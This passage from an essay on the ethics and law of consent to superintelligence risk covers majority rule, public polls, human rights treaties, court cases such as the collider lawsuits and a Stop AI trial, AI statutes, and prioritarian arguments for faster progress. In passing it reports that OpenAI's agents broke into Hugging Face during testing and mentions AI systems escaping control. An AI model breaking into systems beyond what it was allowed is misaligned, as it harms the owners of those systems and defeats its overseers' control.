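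The difference is that the taxi driver has an option that endangers nobody. Whether a majority can authorize superintelligence therefore depends a good deal on whether pausing is more like braking or waiting for the ship. Pausing is close to braking for a healthy 30-year-old, but it is like waiting for the ship for someone with a terminal illness. The demands that sick people can make are discussed later.

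One argument for majority rule is that people who vote for the launch run the same risk of death as people who vote against it, which isn't true when the old vote to conscript the young. But people who lose an election usually accept the result partly because they may win the next one, and extinction would rule that out. Many constitutions require more than a bare majority for changes that are hard to undo, so it would be odd to require less here. Even with a two-thirds majority, though, up to 2.7 billion people could face the risk against their will, and with 90%, up to 800 million could.

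No threshold short of unanimity gives each person control over the risk to her own life. A supporter of the rights-based case who accepts majority rule has therefore replaced the right to refuse, in the second step, with a weaker right to an equal say in the decision. AI companies haven't respected that right either.

### Foreigners and children

The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If Congress voted to allow superintelligence, American voters would, through their representatives, have authorized the risk for themselves and imposed it on the other 96%. Wong discusses geoengineering principles that appeal to the *all-affected principle*, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, this calls for a world vote. Nobody has ever held one, and many of the governments that would have to organize it don't let their own citizens vote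 freely.

An agreement among governments is more realistic. It would count a dictator's signature as the consent of people who never chose him, which is a serious defect. Still, it would be much closer to permission than a decision by the boards of a few companies in California.

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that solar geoengineering may go ahead over the objections of the main contributors to the emissions that caused the climate crisis. Even if those contributors have lost their right to refuse, the argument doesn't help AI developers. Most of the people at risk from AI had no part in creating the danger, and the companies that created it are the ones that want to proceed.

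About 2.4 billion people are under 18, too young to vote in almost every country. Parents can agree to an operation on their child because they are supposed to judge what is good for her, but they generally can't enrol a healthy child in a dangerous experiment for the benefit of others. So a parent could reasonably accept the risk from superintelligence on a child's behalf only if it were a good bet for the child herself.

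An early launch of advanced AI often wouldn't be in a child's interest. A healthy five-year-old will probably still be alive in 20 years, when the technology may be safer, so she loses little by waiting. Her grandfather may die before then and lose any chance to benefit. A mother might well vote for an early launch for herself and a delay for her daughter. The demographer Paul Demeny once proposed giving parents extra votes to cast for their children, and such votes might change the result on this question.

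People not yet born can't consent to any decision with lasting effects, including a decision to wait, so their lack of consent is not a special objection to AI.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Scher and colleagues drew on the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* for their draft treaty. Its signatories say a prohibition should be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and when there is "strong public buy-in". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, launched the statement on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

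Both conditions have to hold, so the prohibition would stay in place even if the whole world voted to take the risk, which is hard to defend on grounds of consent alone. "Buy-in" is also vaguer than consent. The signatories don't say which public they mean, how strong its support must be or who would measure it, and a person can think well of a project without giving permission for it.

The list of signatories is unusually broad. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Bengio, Hinton and Russell, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Mike Mullen, formerly the most senior American military officer. The right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice both signed, as did Prince Harry, Meghan and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

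In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi counted 32,214 signatures soon after the statement's launch. A later copy of the statement's page shows 71,390, and a list of the Future of Life Institute's open letters shows 134,015. Even the largest figure is about one person in 60,000.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but didn't expect them to sign. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a milder text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Musk,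 Hassabis and Amodei have little reason not to sign, because all three have since said that they would slow down if they could, or that they wished for more time.

In July 2026 some of them went a little further. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories had asked the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The request included no promise to use the tools, and the report does not mention asking the public.

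Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, called the statement counterproductive. In thezvi's account of the exchange, Ball thinks a real ban would need a global body with essentially unchecked power, and doesn't see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said never. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a good reply, but child labour laws eventually had to specify an age, and the condition of "strong public buy-in" will eventually need a numerical threshold.

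### Nobody voted on electricity

One reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the statement's two conditions. Probably none has, and Aaronson made the same point about the printing press and the internet.

But people could refuse or limit electricity. A family could keep its oil lamps for another ten years, a town could reject power lines, and a government could write safety rules after the first fires. Countries watched one another and adopted what worked. In effect, people consented in pieces, mostly afterwards, and could take some of that consent back, which would be impossible with an AI system that had killed everyone.

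Voters have also occasionally decided on a technology directly. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to open a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. A majority of 50.5% voted against it, and the plant never opened.

The objection is stronger against Häggström's complaint about jobs and society. The internet transformed the lives of people who never wanted it and is now very hard to live without. If transforming society without a vote is an injustice, then the internet and the steam engine were injustices too. Some people will accept that, but most will conclude that large social changes don't always need a vote.

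On the reading thezvi prefers, the statement covers only steps with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, so companies could keep building ordinary AI products without asking the world for consent.

### What the polls found

Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, said at the launch that no developer had asked humanity whether this was OK. "We did," he added, "and they think it's unacceptable," according to Hardin. But the institute had asked only 2,000 American adults. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the results.

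Researchers who were not running a campaign surveyed Americans a few days later for the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026). Three Australian surveys cover related topics: Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), and the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). Calabrese's *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (2026) gives the dates of the Safe AI Campaign survey.

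| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 64%: no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. 73%: robust regulation. 5%: unregulated development, as now |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | 2,519 US adults, 7–16 October 2025 | Mixed views, with both risks and benefits |
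| Roy Morgan | 3,543 Australian adults, 2–4 October 2025 | 25%: AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years (20% in 2023) |
| University of Queensland | 933 Australians, 2025 | 94%: AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation |
| Safe AI Campaign | Australians, 20–28 January 2026 | 46%: the risks outweigh the benefits. Almost two-thirds: AI is moving too fast |

The American poll is the most relevant because it was specifically about superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Proof that it was safe wouldn't win those people over. Yet half of the respondents expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Many people therefore expect something they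 don't want, which is another reason not to treat their silence as agreement.

Tegmark overstated the result when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure appears to come from subtracting the 5% who support the status quo from 100%, which counts everyone with no opinion as an opponent. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, so most of them want some version of it.

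Answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey behind *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% of Americans agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports that when a different survey in the same period offered Americans a scale of likelihood, an estimated 66% chose "not at all likely". The two questions may not have covered the same number of years, but the results can hardly both be a good guide to what Americans believed. One likely cause of the gap is that people tend to agree with statements put to them. In the first survey, 57.2% also agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in 20 agreed with both.

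Nor does worry about AI mean worry about extinction. The main concerns in the Safe AI Campaign's survey were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse.

No pollster seems to have asked a representative sample what chance of extinction they would accept in return for, say, a cure for cancer or another 50 years of life. Aaronson's own answer, which he calls his Faust parameter, is 2%. It would be very useful to know how many people would give a higher number and how many would say zero.

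The aviation question comes closest. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, according to the University of Queensland. In a population of eight billion, an extinction risk of about one in 53 million a year would cause the same number of expected deaths. Even LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, spread over a century, is about 50 times higher. But the respondents were thinking about AI systems in general, and nobody asked them what they would give up to make AI as safe as flying. Noetel (2026) reports from the same survey that nine in ten Australians said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. This suggests that many people's objections to AI are conditional, and that a well-regulated project might one day win a vote.

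All these surveys come from two rich countries that together have about 5% of the world's people. Häggström claims only that there is a silent majority for slowing down "at least in the West". Whether poorer people would choose differently is covered in the next part of the argument about progress.

Even a perfect worldwide poll wouldn't be consent, because respondents don't know that anyone will treat their answers as permission, and they have no authority over the people who weren't asked. A poll with 64% in favour of superintelligence would not entitle a company to build it. Supporters of the rights-based case likewise don't need polls to show that people are against it, because they treat a lack of permission as a refusal. But the polls do undermine any claim by the companies that the public quietly supports them.

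### Can ordinary people judge this?

Plato thought ruling was a skill, and that letting the people rule was like letting passengers steer a ship. Most voters don't know how a neural network learns, and polling on extinction suggests many have thought about it for a few seconds at most. Perhaps the people who understand a question this technical should decide it.

Medical ethics rejected the objection that laypeople know too little to decide. The surgeon knows more about the heart and supplies the odds, and the patient decides whether to take them. The same division of labour could work for AI. A mother can have a view on whether a cure for cancer is worth a 1% chance of losing her children without understanding how engineers train a model.

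Letting voters decide based on experts' estimates works less well when the experts can't supply the odds. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey disagreed so widely that voters would have to choose which experts to believe. But this is at least as much a problem for rule by experts, since somebody would still have to choose which of them to obey. Many of the people who know the technology best also stand to make a lot of money from it.

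Defenders of voting sometimes appeal to a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician. If each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority of a large group will nearly always be right. With 10,001 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 51% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 49% of the time. People who watch the same videos also don't judge independently, so the theorem is little reassurance on a question where a whole public could share one mistake.

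The objection that the public can't understand the question casts more doubt on how good a vote would be than on whether one is needed. Understanding is a condition of valid consent, so if the public can't understand the question, it can't have consented, and the objection doesn't help the companies. When a patient is unfit to decide, the surgeon has to find someone with the authority to decide for her, because his skill at surgery doesn't give him that authority.

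People can also learn about a question before answering it. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens spent several weekends listening to experts and debating. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people from around the world, drawn by lottery, did something similar on climate change. It had no power over anyone, but a similar assembly on superintelligence would show what people think once they have had the question explained to them, which a web survey can't do.

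## Does human rights law already protect people from this risk?

Most governments have promised by treaty to protect people's lives. If that promise covers extinction from AI, they have a legal duty to act now, whatever a poll or an assembly might conclude.

The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. Under article 6, everyone has a right to life, the law must protect that right, and "no one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life". Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights likewise requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. Neither article mentions risk, so the legal case for regulating AI depends on how courts and UN bodies have interpreted them.

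### From the right to life to a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments must already regulate AI to prevent extinction. All three are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The ban on arbitrary killing binds governments and not companies. The UN has principles that ask businesses to respect human rights, but they aren't legally binding.
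2. Governments must also protect people from one another. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019), an interpretation of article 6 by the body that monitors the Covenant, extends this duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies.
3. The duty crosses borders. A government must control companies on its territory whose activities foreseeably endanger people abroad.
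4. The threat doesn't have to be certain. Under the *precautionary principle*, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off measures against serious or irreversible damage.
5. So governments must pass laws to license and supervise AI development, and must assess its dangers as it goes on.

The second step has good support. The committee even holds that a government can violate article 6 when nobody dies, which supports the view that the sleeping woman was wronged even though her attacker fired an empty chamber. But the committee's comments are influential, not binding, and this one requires only reasonable measures that "do not impose disproportionate burdens" on the state. A government could argue that halting an entire industry is such a burden.

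The fourth step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues cite scholars who think the precautionary principle now applies well beyond the environment, but also a World Trade Organization panel that said in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law. The UN Human Rights Committee mentions precaution only in its paragraph on the environment and climate, where it asks governments merely to "pay due regard" to it.

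It is also unclear whether the principle requires governments to act or only allows them to. Trade law better supports the second reading. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A government that restricted AI could use the same defence if another country complained. The principle is therefore a good reply to the claim that a pause would be illegal, but it doesn't yet show that failing to pause is illegal.

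Druzin and colleagues want to go further and make developers prove that their products are safe before selling them. They concede that this reading lacks enough international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills on the Uruguay River. In its general comment, the UN Human Rights Committee comes closest to such a requirement on autonomous weapons, which it thinks nobody should develop until someone has established that their use would comply with article 6. Häggström wants to put a similar burden on AI companies, but the Committee's position applies only to weapons.

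Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because it has courts and committees that hear complaints, but these have little power over the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The United States ratified the Covenant but declared that people can't rely on it directly in American courts, and the country doesn't let individuals complain to the committee. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Both may still owe a duty to protect life under customary international law, which binds countries whatever treaties they have signed, but someone would have to find a court willing to enforce it.

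### Landslides, methane and a nuclear power station

The European Court of Human Rights has the longest record of judgments on dangers that governments fail to control. Druzin and colleagues rely on several of them.

| Case | The danger | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland (1997) | Residents feared an accident at a nearby nuclear power station and opposed its new licence | The residents lost, because they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger |
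| Osman v. United Kingdom (1998) | A teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father | The police had not violated the right to life, because they could not have known of a real and immediate risk |
| Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004) | Methane exploded at a rubbish tip and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned officials | Turkey violated the right to life |
| Budayeva v. Russia (2008) | Mudslides hit a town whose officials had ignored warnings | Russia violated the right to life |
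| Tătar v. Romania (2009) | A gold mine spilled water containing cyanide | Romania violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess the risks and inform the public |

Druzin and colleagues read the last three as evidence that the duty covers dangers that might never materialise. The reasoning in these judgments points that way, and in Tătar the judges referred to the precautionary principle. But in all three cases the claimants came to court after the disaster.

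The Swiss residents were in a position much closer to that of people worried about AI, since they feared a rare catastrophe and wanted to prevent it. They lost, although their case concerned the right to a court hearing rather than the right to life. Courts can't protect anyone from extinction if they will act only after a disaster.

The rubbish tip case is still a useful comparison for supporters of a pause. Turkish officials had an expert report warning of the danger and did nothing, and governments today have warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the AI companies. Unlike the risk of a methane explosion, however, the risk from AI is disputed.

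### Climate change

Climate cases resemble the AI case in other ways. In both, the danger is global and lies in the future, and many governments contribute to it. In 1991, when climate science was less settled than it is now, Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN, Robert van Lierop, argued that small islands couldn't wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

In Billy v. Australia (2022), people from the low-lying Torres Strait Islands complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that Australia had not protected them from rising seas. Druzin and colleagues point out that the committee was willing to consider a threat to life 10 to 15 years away, but they don't mention that the islanders lost on that point. The committee found violations of their rights to family life and culture, but not of their right to life, partly because 10 to 15 years left Australia time to protect them.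 A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI for as long as the danger seems a decade off.

A claim similar to the islanders' had more success in April 2024. In Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who are especially likely to die in heatwaves. By 16 votes to one, the judges held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to adopt a proper climate policy, including a limit on its total emissions. They also rejected the argument that one small country makes little difference.

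If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government would have to set a limit on the total risk it allows and enforce it. Three features of the judgment make that uncertain:

- The judges relied on decades of reports by the UN's climate panel, which show broad scientific agreement. AI researchers have reached no such agreement.
- The judges stressed that climate change differs from the pollution cases they had decided before, and they wrote special rules for it. They might not extend those rules to AI.
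- They heard the association's claim but turned away four women who had sued as individuals, because none was affected intensely enough.

The last point is a problem for the rights-based case, in which each person has her own complaint. Extinction would affect everyone equally, so no individual could show that she was in more danger than anyone else. On the same day, the court refused to hear a case that young people from Portugal had brought against 32 other countries over their emissions, because the young people were outside those countries' jurisdiction. A farmer in Kenya suing the United Kingdom over a laboratory in London would face the same obstacle. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a broader view of states' duties to people abroad.

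The International Court of Justice gave its own opinion on climate change in July 2025, a few months after Druzin and colleagues published their argument. The judges unanimously held that every country has a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that a government can breach it by failing to regulate private companies. They said this duty requires precaution. The opinion considerably strengthens the fourth step of the legal argument, even though it is only advisory. But the duty protects the environment, and the judges were dealing with a danger that scientists agree on. Lawyers would have to argue by analogy to apply it to AI, and no international court has yet accepted the analogy.

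### The lawsuits against the collider

People have asked courts to prevent the end of the world before. Several critics of the Large Hadron Collider went to court even though physicists had reviewed its safety and found no danger.

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the American government from supporting the collider until it had done more safety checks. A judge dismissed the case that September. In 2010 an appeals court rejected Wagner's appeal, holding that a "speculative fear of future harm" did not give him *standing*, the legal right to bring a case. The judges added that Europeans had built the collider and the American government did not control it, so the government's failure to write an environmental report could not cause the Earth's destruction.

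In August 2008 another group, including the German chemist Otto Rössler, asked the Strasbourg court for an emergency order and invoked the right to life. The court refused, and the collider started up the next month.

Germany's constitutional court dealt more directly with the question of proof. A German woman wanted her government to use its influence at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, to stop the experiments. The court rejected her complaint in 2010, holding that even if the feared damage was the destruction of the Earth, she had to show a conceivable way for the experiments to cause it, and that a general distrust of the laws of physics wasn't enough.

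That rule is sensible, since otherwise anyone could stop anything by imagining a big enough disaster. An AI claimant could probably satisfy it. She could describe how a system might escape control, cite the 2026 break-ins as small examples, and quote the company's own chief executive on the danger. AI researchers are divided about the risk, whereas the physics profession rejected the claims of the collider's critics.

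Standing and timing would be harder. An American court could call a 10% chance of extinction within a decade speculative, and say that a danger shared by everyone is a matter for Congress. The American judges in the collider case never ruled on whether the collider was safe. A court may likewise never consider even strong evidence of danger if the claimant can't get past these preliminary questions.

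### A jury hears the argument

Protesters can also put the danger before a court by breaking the law and pleading necessity. On 22 February 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI, including Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), the police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused.

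Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue that she broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that the defence subpoenaed Altman to testify, but a court quashed the subpoena. Russell did testify for her. According to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026), he argued that developers of ever more capable AI should have to give rigorous safety guarantees.

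The jury convicted her on all four counts in June 2026. The judge then dismissed one count, interference with a business, on free-speech grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026). She got 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's offices. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026) describes her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

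NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* (2026) reports that David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports Kaufmyn, said the jury had rejected the necessity defence. Jurors don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't show that they thought AI was safe. In California, a defendant who pleads necessity must show that she acted in an emergency and had no adequate legal alternative. Kaufmyn could have protested on the pavement, and 22 February was a Saturday, which made an emergency harder to show. Even a juror who accepted everything Russell said could doubt that padlocking one office door would prevent extinction.

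Stop AI planned the same defence for two other members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, over blockades in 2024, but Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in the city.

### What AI laws ask of developers

No AI law now in force in the European Union, the United States or China requires a company to get the public's permission before building a dangerous system.

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model from the market. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, although tests can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

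The United States has no federal law of this kind. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety, which Druzin and colleagues say did not address extinction. In California, a law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report on a new model's risks when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In 2024, the state's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm and to take reasonable care to prevent it. That bill also gave the public no role.

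China comes closest to requiring permission. Since 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms, and in practice it can't launch until officials are satisfied. But the officials mostly care about the content a system might produce, they answer to the Communist Party, and the rules don't cover a model that a company keeps in its laboratory.

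Companies in other industries often need a regulator's permission. A drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine, and an electricity company needs a licence before it starts up a reactor. If courts accepted Druzin and colleagues' argument, it would probably lead to a similar requirement for AI.

### Protection without permission

A licensing system would still fall short of what the rights-based case demands. A government that inspected every laboratory, capped the risk at a level its experts thought reasonable, and let development continue would probably have met its duty under article 6. Human rights law would not support an objection from someone who had never agreed to the remaining risk, because the duty to protect life requires governments to take care, not to get consent. Courts also give governments a good deal of freedom in choosing how to take care.

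In one respect, though, the law is stricter than the moral argument. The moral objection would disappear if everybody agreed to the risk, but a referendum wouldn't release a government from article 6, since human rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. So the law gives some protection to people who lose a vote on superintelligence.

The Covenant does explicitly require consent in article 7, which forbids medical or scientific experiments on anyone without "his free consent", a rule that echoes the Nuremberg Code. If building superintelligence were literally an experiment on humanity, as Yampolskiy says, article 7 would require the consent that article 6 doesn't. A court would probably reject that argument. The drafters had in mind people whom researchers study, and a company building superintelligence isn't studying the people it might kill. If endangering people with a new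 technology counted as experimenting on them, the same rule would have required the first railways to get consent from everyone they endangered.

Article 6 could still require a pause on grounds that do not involve consent. If the risk were near 10% and no inspection or licence could reduce it, stopping development would probably be the only reasonable measure left to a government. Whether Article 6 requires a pause therefore depends on the size of the risk and on whether safety work can reduce it, and no court has yet ruled on either question.

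## Can the sick and the poor demand faster progress?

People dying of diseases that doctors can't yet cure also have a right to life. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, a ten-year pause would lead to about 620 million deaths, roughly eight times as many as in the Second World War.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that AI could deal with many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. He calls it "a form of murder" when people die because AI that would have saved them was blocked.

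Consider a 45-year-old woman with motor neurone disease, who will probably die within three years. Supporters of a pause tell her that nobody may gamble with her life without asking her. She can reply that they haven't asked her about the pause either, and that she is almost certain to die under it. She can add that waiting is easiest for people who are young, healthy and living in rich countries.

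Her reply gives her *standing*, meaning that she can make a moral demand that someone else has a duty to answer. Anyone who wants a pause owes her a reason for it, but it is less clear that anyone owes her the technology.

### How many deaths could AI prevent, and how soon?

The figure of 62 million lives a year is an upper limit on the deaths that delay would cause. It includes every death, even murders and drownings, and is based on the assumptions that AI would certainly succeed and that its cures would reach everyone at once.

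New medicines take years to reach patients. In the United States, a company first gives a drug to between 20 and 80 people to see whether it is safe enough for more testing, then to a few hundred, and then to as many as several thousand. A group of patients that sued the American drug regulator in 2003 claimed that testing took nearly seven years for the average drug. Manufacture and delivery take more time. Scientists developed vaccines against COVID-19 in under a year, but by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose. For the same reasons, Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of human-level generality would lower death rates quickly. He is much more hopeful about superintelligence, though it would also have to test its drugs on people.

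A long wait for cures after a launch changes who dies because of a delay, but doesn't reduce the number of deaths. Suppose cures arrive ten years after a launch. If the launch is delayed by a year, the cures are too, and the people who die in that extra year, about ten years after the original launch date, would otherwise have lived. The woman with motor neurone disease will be dead by then on either timetable, so she loses nothing by the pause. An early launch would expose her to a risk of extinction in return for a cure she would never receive.

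The fact that 170,000 people will die today is a weaker argument for hurrying than it sounds, because launching an AI system today would save few or none of them. The people with the strongest complaint about a pause are those who would live just long enough to be saved if there were no pause, and nobody can identify them.

If AI could eventually prevent half of all deaths, and the launch has a 90% chance of going well, each year of delay leads to about 28 million more deaths in expectation. If AI could prevent only a twentieth of deaths, the figure is still nearly three million a year.

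### Extra weight for the worse off

A *prioritarian* view gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom illustrates it with the example of a rich man who is out of cash and needs a taxi home. A hundred-dollar note might do him as much good as it would do a poor man, but a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor man, because his life is going worse.

Bostrom argues that this weighting favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for better odds. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to each life, and the choice were now or never. Launching would then raise the life expectancy of someone with five years left at any risk of death below 80%. For someone with 60 years left, the limit is 25%.

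A small example shows how much the weighting can matter. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, eight have five years left to live and the other 92 have 43, an average of about 40. A successful launch adds 20 years to every life. Launching now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and ten years of safety work would cut that to 2%.

- Each of the eight can expect 22.5 more years from a launch now and only five from a later one, which they won't live to see. Waiting costs each of them 17.5 years.
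- Each of the 92 can expect 56.7 more years from a launch now and 61.9 from a later one. Waiting gains each of them 5.2 years.

If everyone's years count equally, waiting is better by 482 years to 140. Launching now is better if a year for one of the eight counts more than about 3.4 times as much as a year for anyone else. If the safety work cut the risk only to 8%, a weight of 1.4 would be enough. Prioritarian weighting can therefore easily favor launching now when delay adds little safety, but the weighting must be quite heavy to do so when delay adds a lot.

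This result depends on cures arriving on the day of the launch. If cures took ten years, the eight would die before benefiting, and launching early would lower their life expectancy from five years to 4.5. A prioritarian would then have no reason to launch early for their sake.

Bostrom also asks whether age should affect how badly off a person counts as being. He considers four views, which differ on whom to favour.

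| Who counts as worse off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| People with fewer years left | The old and the dying | Earlier |
| People who have lived fewer years so far | The young | Pulls towards later |
| People whose whole lives will be shorter | In rich countries, older people more than the young | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| People who may die before about 70 (the "full cup" view) | The young | Much later |

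Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, and both will die at 30 without treatment. There is only one dose of a drug that would let whoever takes it live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived fewer years so far. The third view, which Bostrom finds more plausible, gives them equal claims because both would otherwise live to 30.

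The full cup view holds that about 70 years fill a human life like a cup, and that extra years add little good. An old person would then have little to gain or lose from an AI launch, while a child could lose most of her life. Accepting this view would greatly weaken Bostrom's case for an early launch, but he thinks it confuses age with the illness, loneliness and pain that usually come with age today, and that a healthy 90-year-old with her friends around her would have plenty to live for. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for these patients underestimated how much they wanted to live.

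That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they have as strong a claim on others to help them, or to accept danger for their sake, as someone who would otherwise die at 20. The third view already accounts for this difference, since a person who dies at 20 has the shorter life. On that view, the worst-off people are children who die in early childhood, and most of them live in poor countries.

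The old, the sick and the poor don't all have the same interest in faster progress. Half of Uganda's population is under 18, and a healthy Ugandan teenager has far more years left than a retired banker in Zurich. A prioritarian gives her interests more weight because she is worse off, but if we count only years of life, she benefits from waiting. Bostrom replies that people in rich countries can still expect more remaining years on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. But he notes that the gap in life expectancy, which can exceed 25 years at birth, is considerably smaller for remaining years. Poverty therefore adds something to the prioritarian case for speed, but much less than age and illness do.

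### Does need give a right to endanger others?

Even if all of this favours the dying, prioritarianism ranks outcomes, and a moral constraint can forbid the act that would bring about the best one. Suppose a surgeon has five patients who will each die this week without a different organ, and a healthy man comes in for a check-up. The surgeon could kill him and save all five. They are much worse off than he is, but almost everybody thinks the surgeon may not do it.

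The usual explanation is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished four ways of being involved in a harmful chain of events. A person does harm by starting the chain or by keeping it going when it would have stopped. She allows harm by removing an obstacle that would have stopped the chain or by failing to stop it. Foot thought people have strong rights against interference and weaker rights to aid. A developer whose AI kills people has started the chain, while one who decides not to build the AI has, at worst, failed to stop a disease.

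James Rachels provides the best philosophical support for Andreessen's argument. He compared two men who would each gain from the death of a young cousin. Smith drowns the boy in his bath. Jones comes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Rachels thought that Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If he is right, somebody who lets 62 million people die each year bears heavy responsibility for their deaths.

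Warren Quinn replied that the distinction is about what it takes to justify an act, and has little to do with how wicked an unjustified act is. You have a stronger right to keep a stranger out of your house than to keep the police out, because the police can more easily have a good reason to come in. But an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an ordinary break-in. Similarly, much weaker reasons can justify letting someone die than killing her, but letting her die without justification may be as bad as killing her. Jones had no decent reason. Preventing a serious risk to everybody's life is a very good reason to hold back a technology, so "murder" is the wrong word for a pause, even if the pause turns out to be a mistake.

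Quinn also explained why the healthy man's refusal should count. If others could take his body apart whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would belong to the community, and his say over it would mean nothing. His say would also mean nothing if it disappeared as soon as enough sick people needed him to run a risk.

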